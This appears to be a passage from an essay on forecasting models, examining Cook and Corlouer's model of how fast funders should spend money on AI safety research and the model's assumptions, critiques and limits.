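chance of success if AGI arrives now = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

Here l is the steepness of the curve and S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance. For each moment, the model multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives then and discounts the result by 2 per cent a year for other catastrophes. It then adds up the discounted results, and a computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

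The exponent of 0.3 explains much of the result. If a funder waits a year at 20 per cent growth, the extra money buys only about 5.6 per cent more research, since 1.2^0.3 is 1.056. The funder therefore gains little by waiting and risks AGI arriving in the meantime. But spending everything at once is also wasteful, because the same sum produces about 60 per cent more research if the funder spreads it evenly over two years.

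Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent of their capital on AI safety each year, and concluded that they should spend at least 5 per cent and in some cases up to 35 per cent. The highest figure applies if the median date for AGI is 2030 and AGI is hard to make safe. If it is equally hard but the median date is 2050, the best rate is 5 or 6 per cent. Compared with spending 4 per cent a year, the best schedule improves the chance of success by 1.6 to 39 per cent, depending on the date and the difficulty. These improvements are relative, so one of 15 per cent would raise a 30 per cent chance of success to 34.5 per cent.

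These figures assume that the funder knows all the parameters. When Cook later gave nearly all of them ranges, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8 per cent before then and 6 per cent afterwards. These runs used few samples and allowed some last-minute spending once AGI was clearly close, which probably lowered the rates. Still, the case for spending somewhat more than 3 per cent looks much stronger than the case for spending 35 per cent. A simpler model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, never gave a rate above 5 per cent, even when AGI was likely soon.

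The model has about 40 parameters, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more". It is also hard to understand. The best spending rate rises if research is easy to divide among many people, which makes sense, but it also rises if research is very hard to divide. Cook and Corlouer left that result for later work. The computer also doesn't always find the best schedule.

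A reviewer found what looked like a mistake in how the model treats last-minute spending. The return on last-minute research spending has an exponent of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.3, so how it compares with ordinary spending depends on the unit of money. If the funder spends a billion dollars in a year, ordinary spending produces 5.6 times as much research as last-minute spending when the model counts in millions of dollars, and 178 times as much when it counts in single dollars. Cook replied that the main results assumed no last-minute spending and so avoided this problem. The reviewer had also noticed other mistakes, and thought that together they made the model's numbers unreliable.

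The assumption of a single funder matters more, because correcting it would change the kind of model. The reviewer thought the approach was roughly right for someone who controls the whole budget, but a funder who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will respond. Suppose a patient funder wants total spending to be 5 per cent of everyone's capital. If an impatient funder holds 40 per cent of the capital and spends 12 per cent of it, total spending is already 4.8 per cent. The patient funder should spend only a third of one per cent of its own money. If it spent 5 per cent, the total would be 7.8 per cent. A model that includes these responses is a game, like the race models of AI developers, and it quickly becomes too hard to solve as modellers add the other details. Cook thought one big actor was a good enough approximation, because these funders share a goal.

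The money equation also leaves out sudden changes. More than half of the wealth behind the starting estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published. Their range for the starting money included such a loss, but because the equation assumes smooth growth, it omits the risk that a funder who waits to spend money could lose it.

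The model leaves out research by outsiders, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially if AGI is far off. If academics and companies do most of the safety research anyway, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that extra spending always helps. Readers suggested that funders might already have paid for every project worth funding, or that lavish spending would damage their reputation. Either could reverse the advice to spend more, so a funder would learn more by looking for good unfunded projects than by refining the other parameters.

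### How much detail each purpose needs

Readers of a public forecast have different stakes, so their break-even probabilities differ. The difference between 0.6 and 0.8 doesn't matter to the government with a break-even of 0.46, but it would change the decision of a reader whose break-even is 0.7. A public forecast therefore justifies more work than a private one. That work should go into estimating the probability of arrival by various dates, because readers can't tell from a median alone whether the probability exceeds their own break-even.

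A modeller needs far less detail to explain a mechanism. Cook and Corlouer let users switch off most features of their model, leaving only money, research and the chance of success. A user could start there and add one feature at a time to find out why spending should be faster when research is hard to divide.

A model for comparing policies needs detail where the policies differ and where other people's reactions could change how the policies rank. A funder choosing only a yearly total could probably combine research and influence into one stock, since the best schedules split the money about evenly between them, but a funder deciding between a laboratory and a lobbying group needs to model them separately. If other funders would cut their spending in response, a crude model with two funders is more useful than a detailed model with one.

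A model meant to show one's reasoning should be simple enough for a reader to check. Publishing 40 guesses is honest, but few readers will examine them all, whereas anyone can redo the AI Futures Project's three-parameter calculation by hand. A forecaster who has both kinds of model can publish the short one as the argument and use the long one to look for omissions that would move a reader past a break-even point. Any such omission belongs in the short model, even if it makes the calculation harder to follow.
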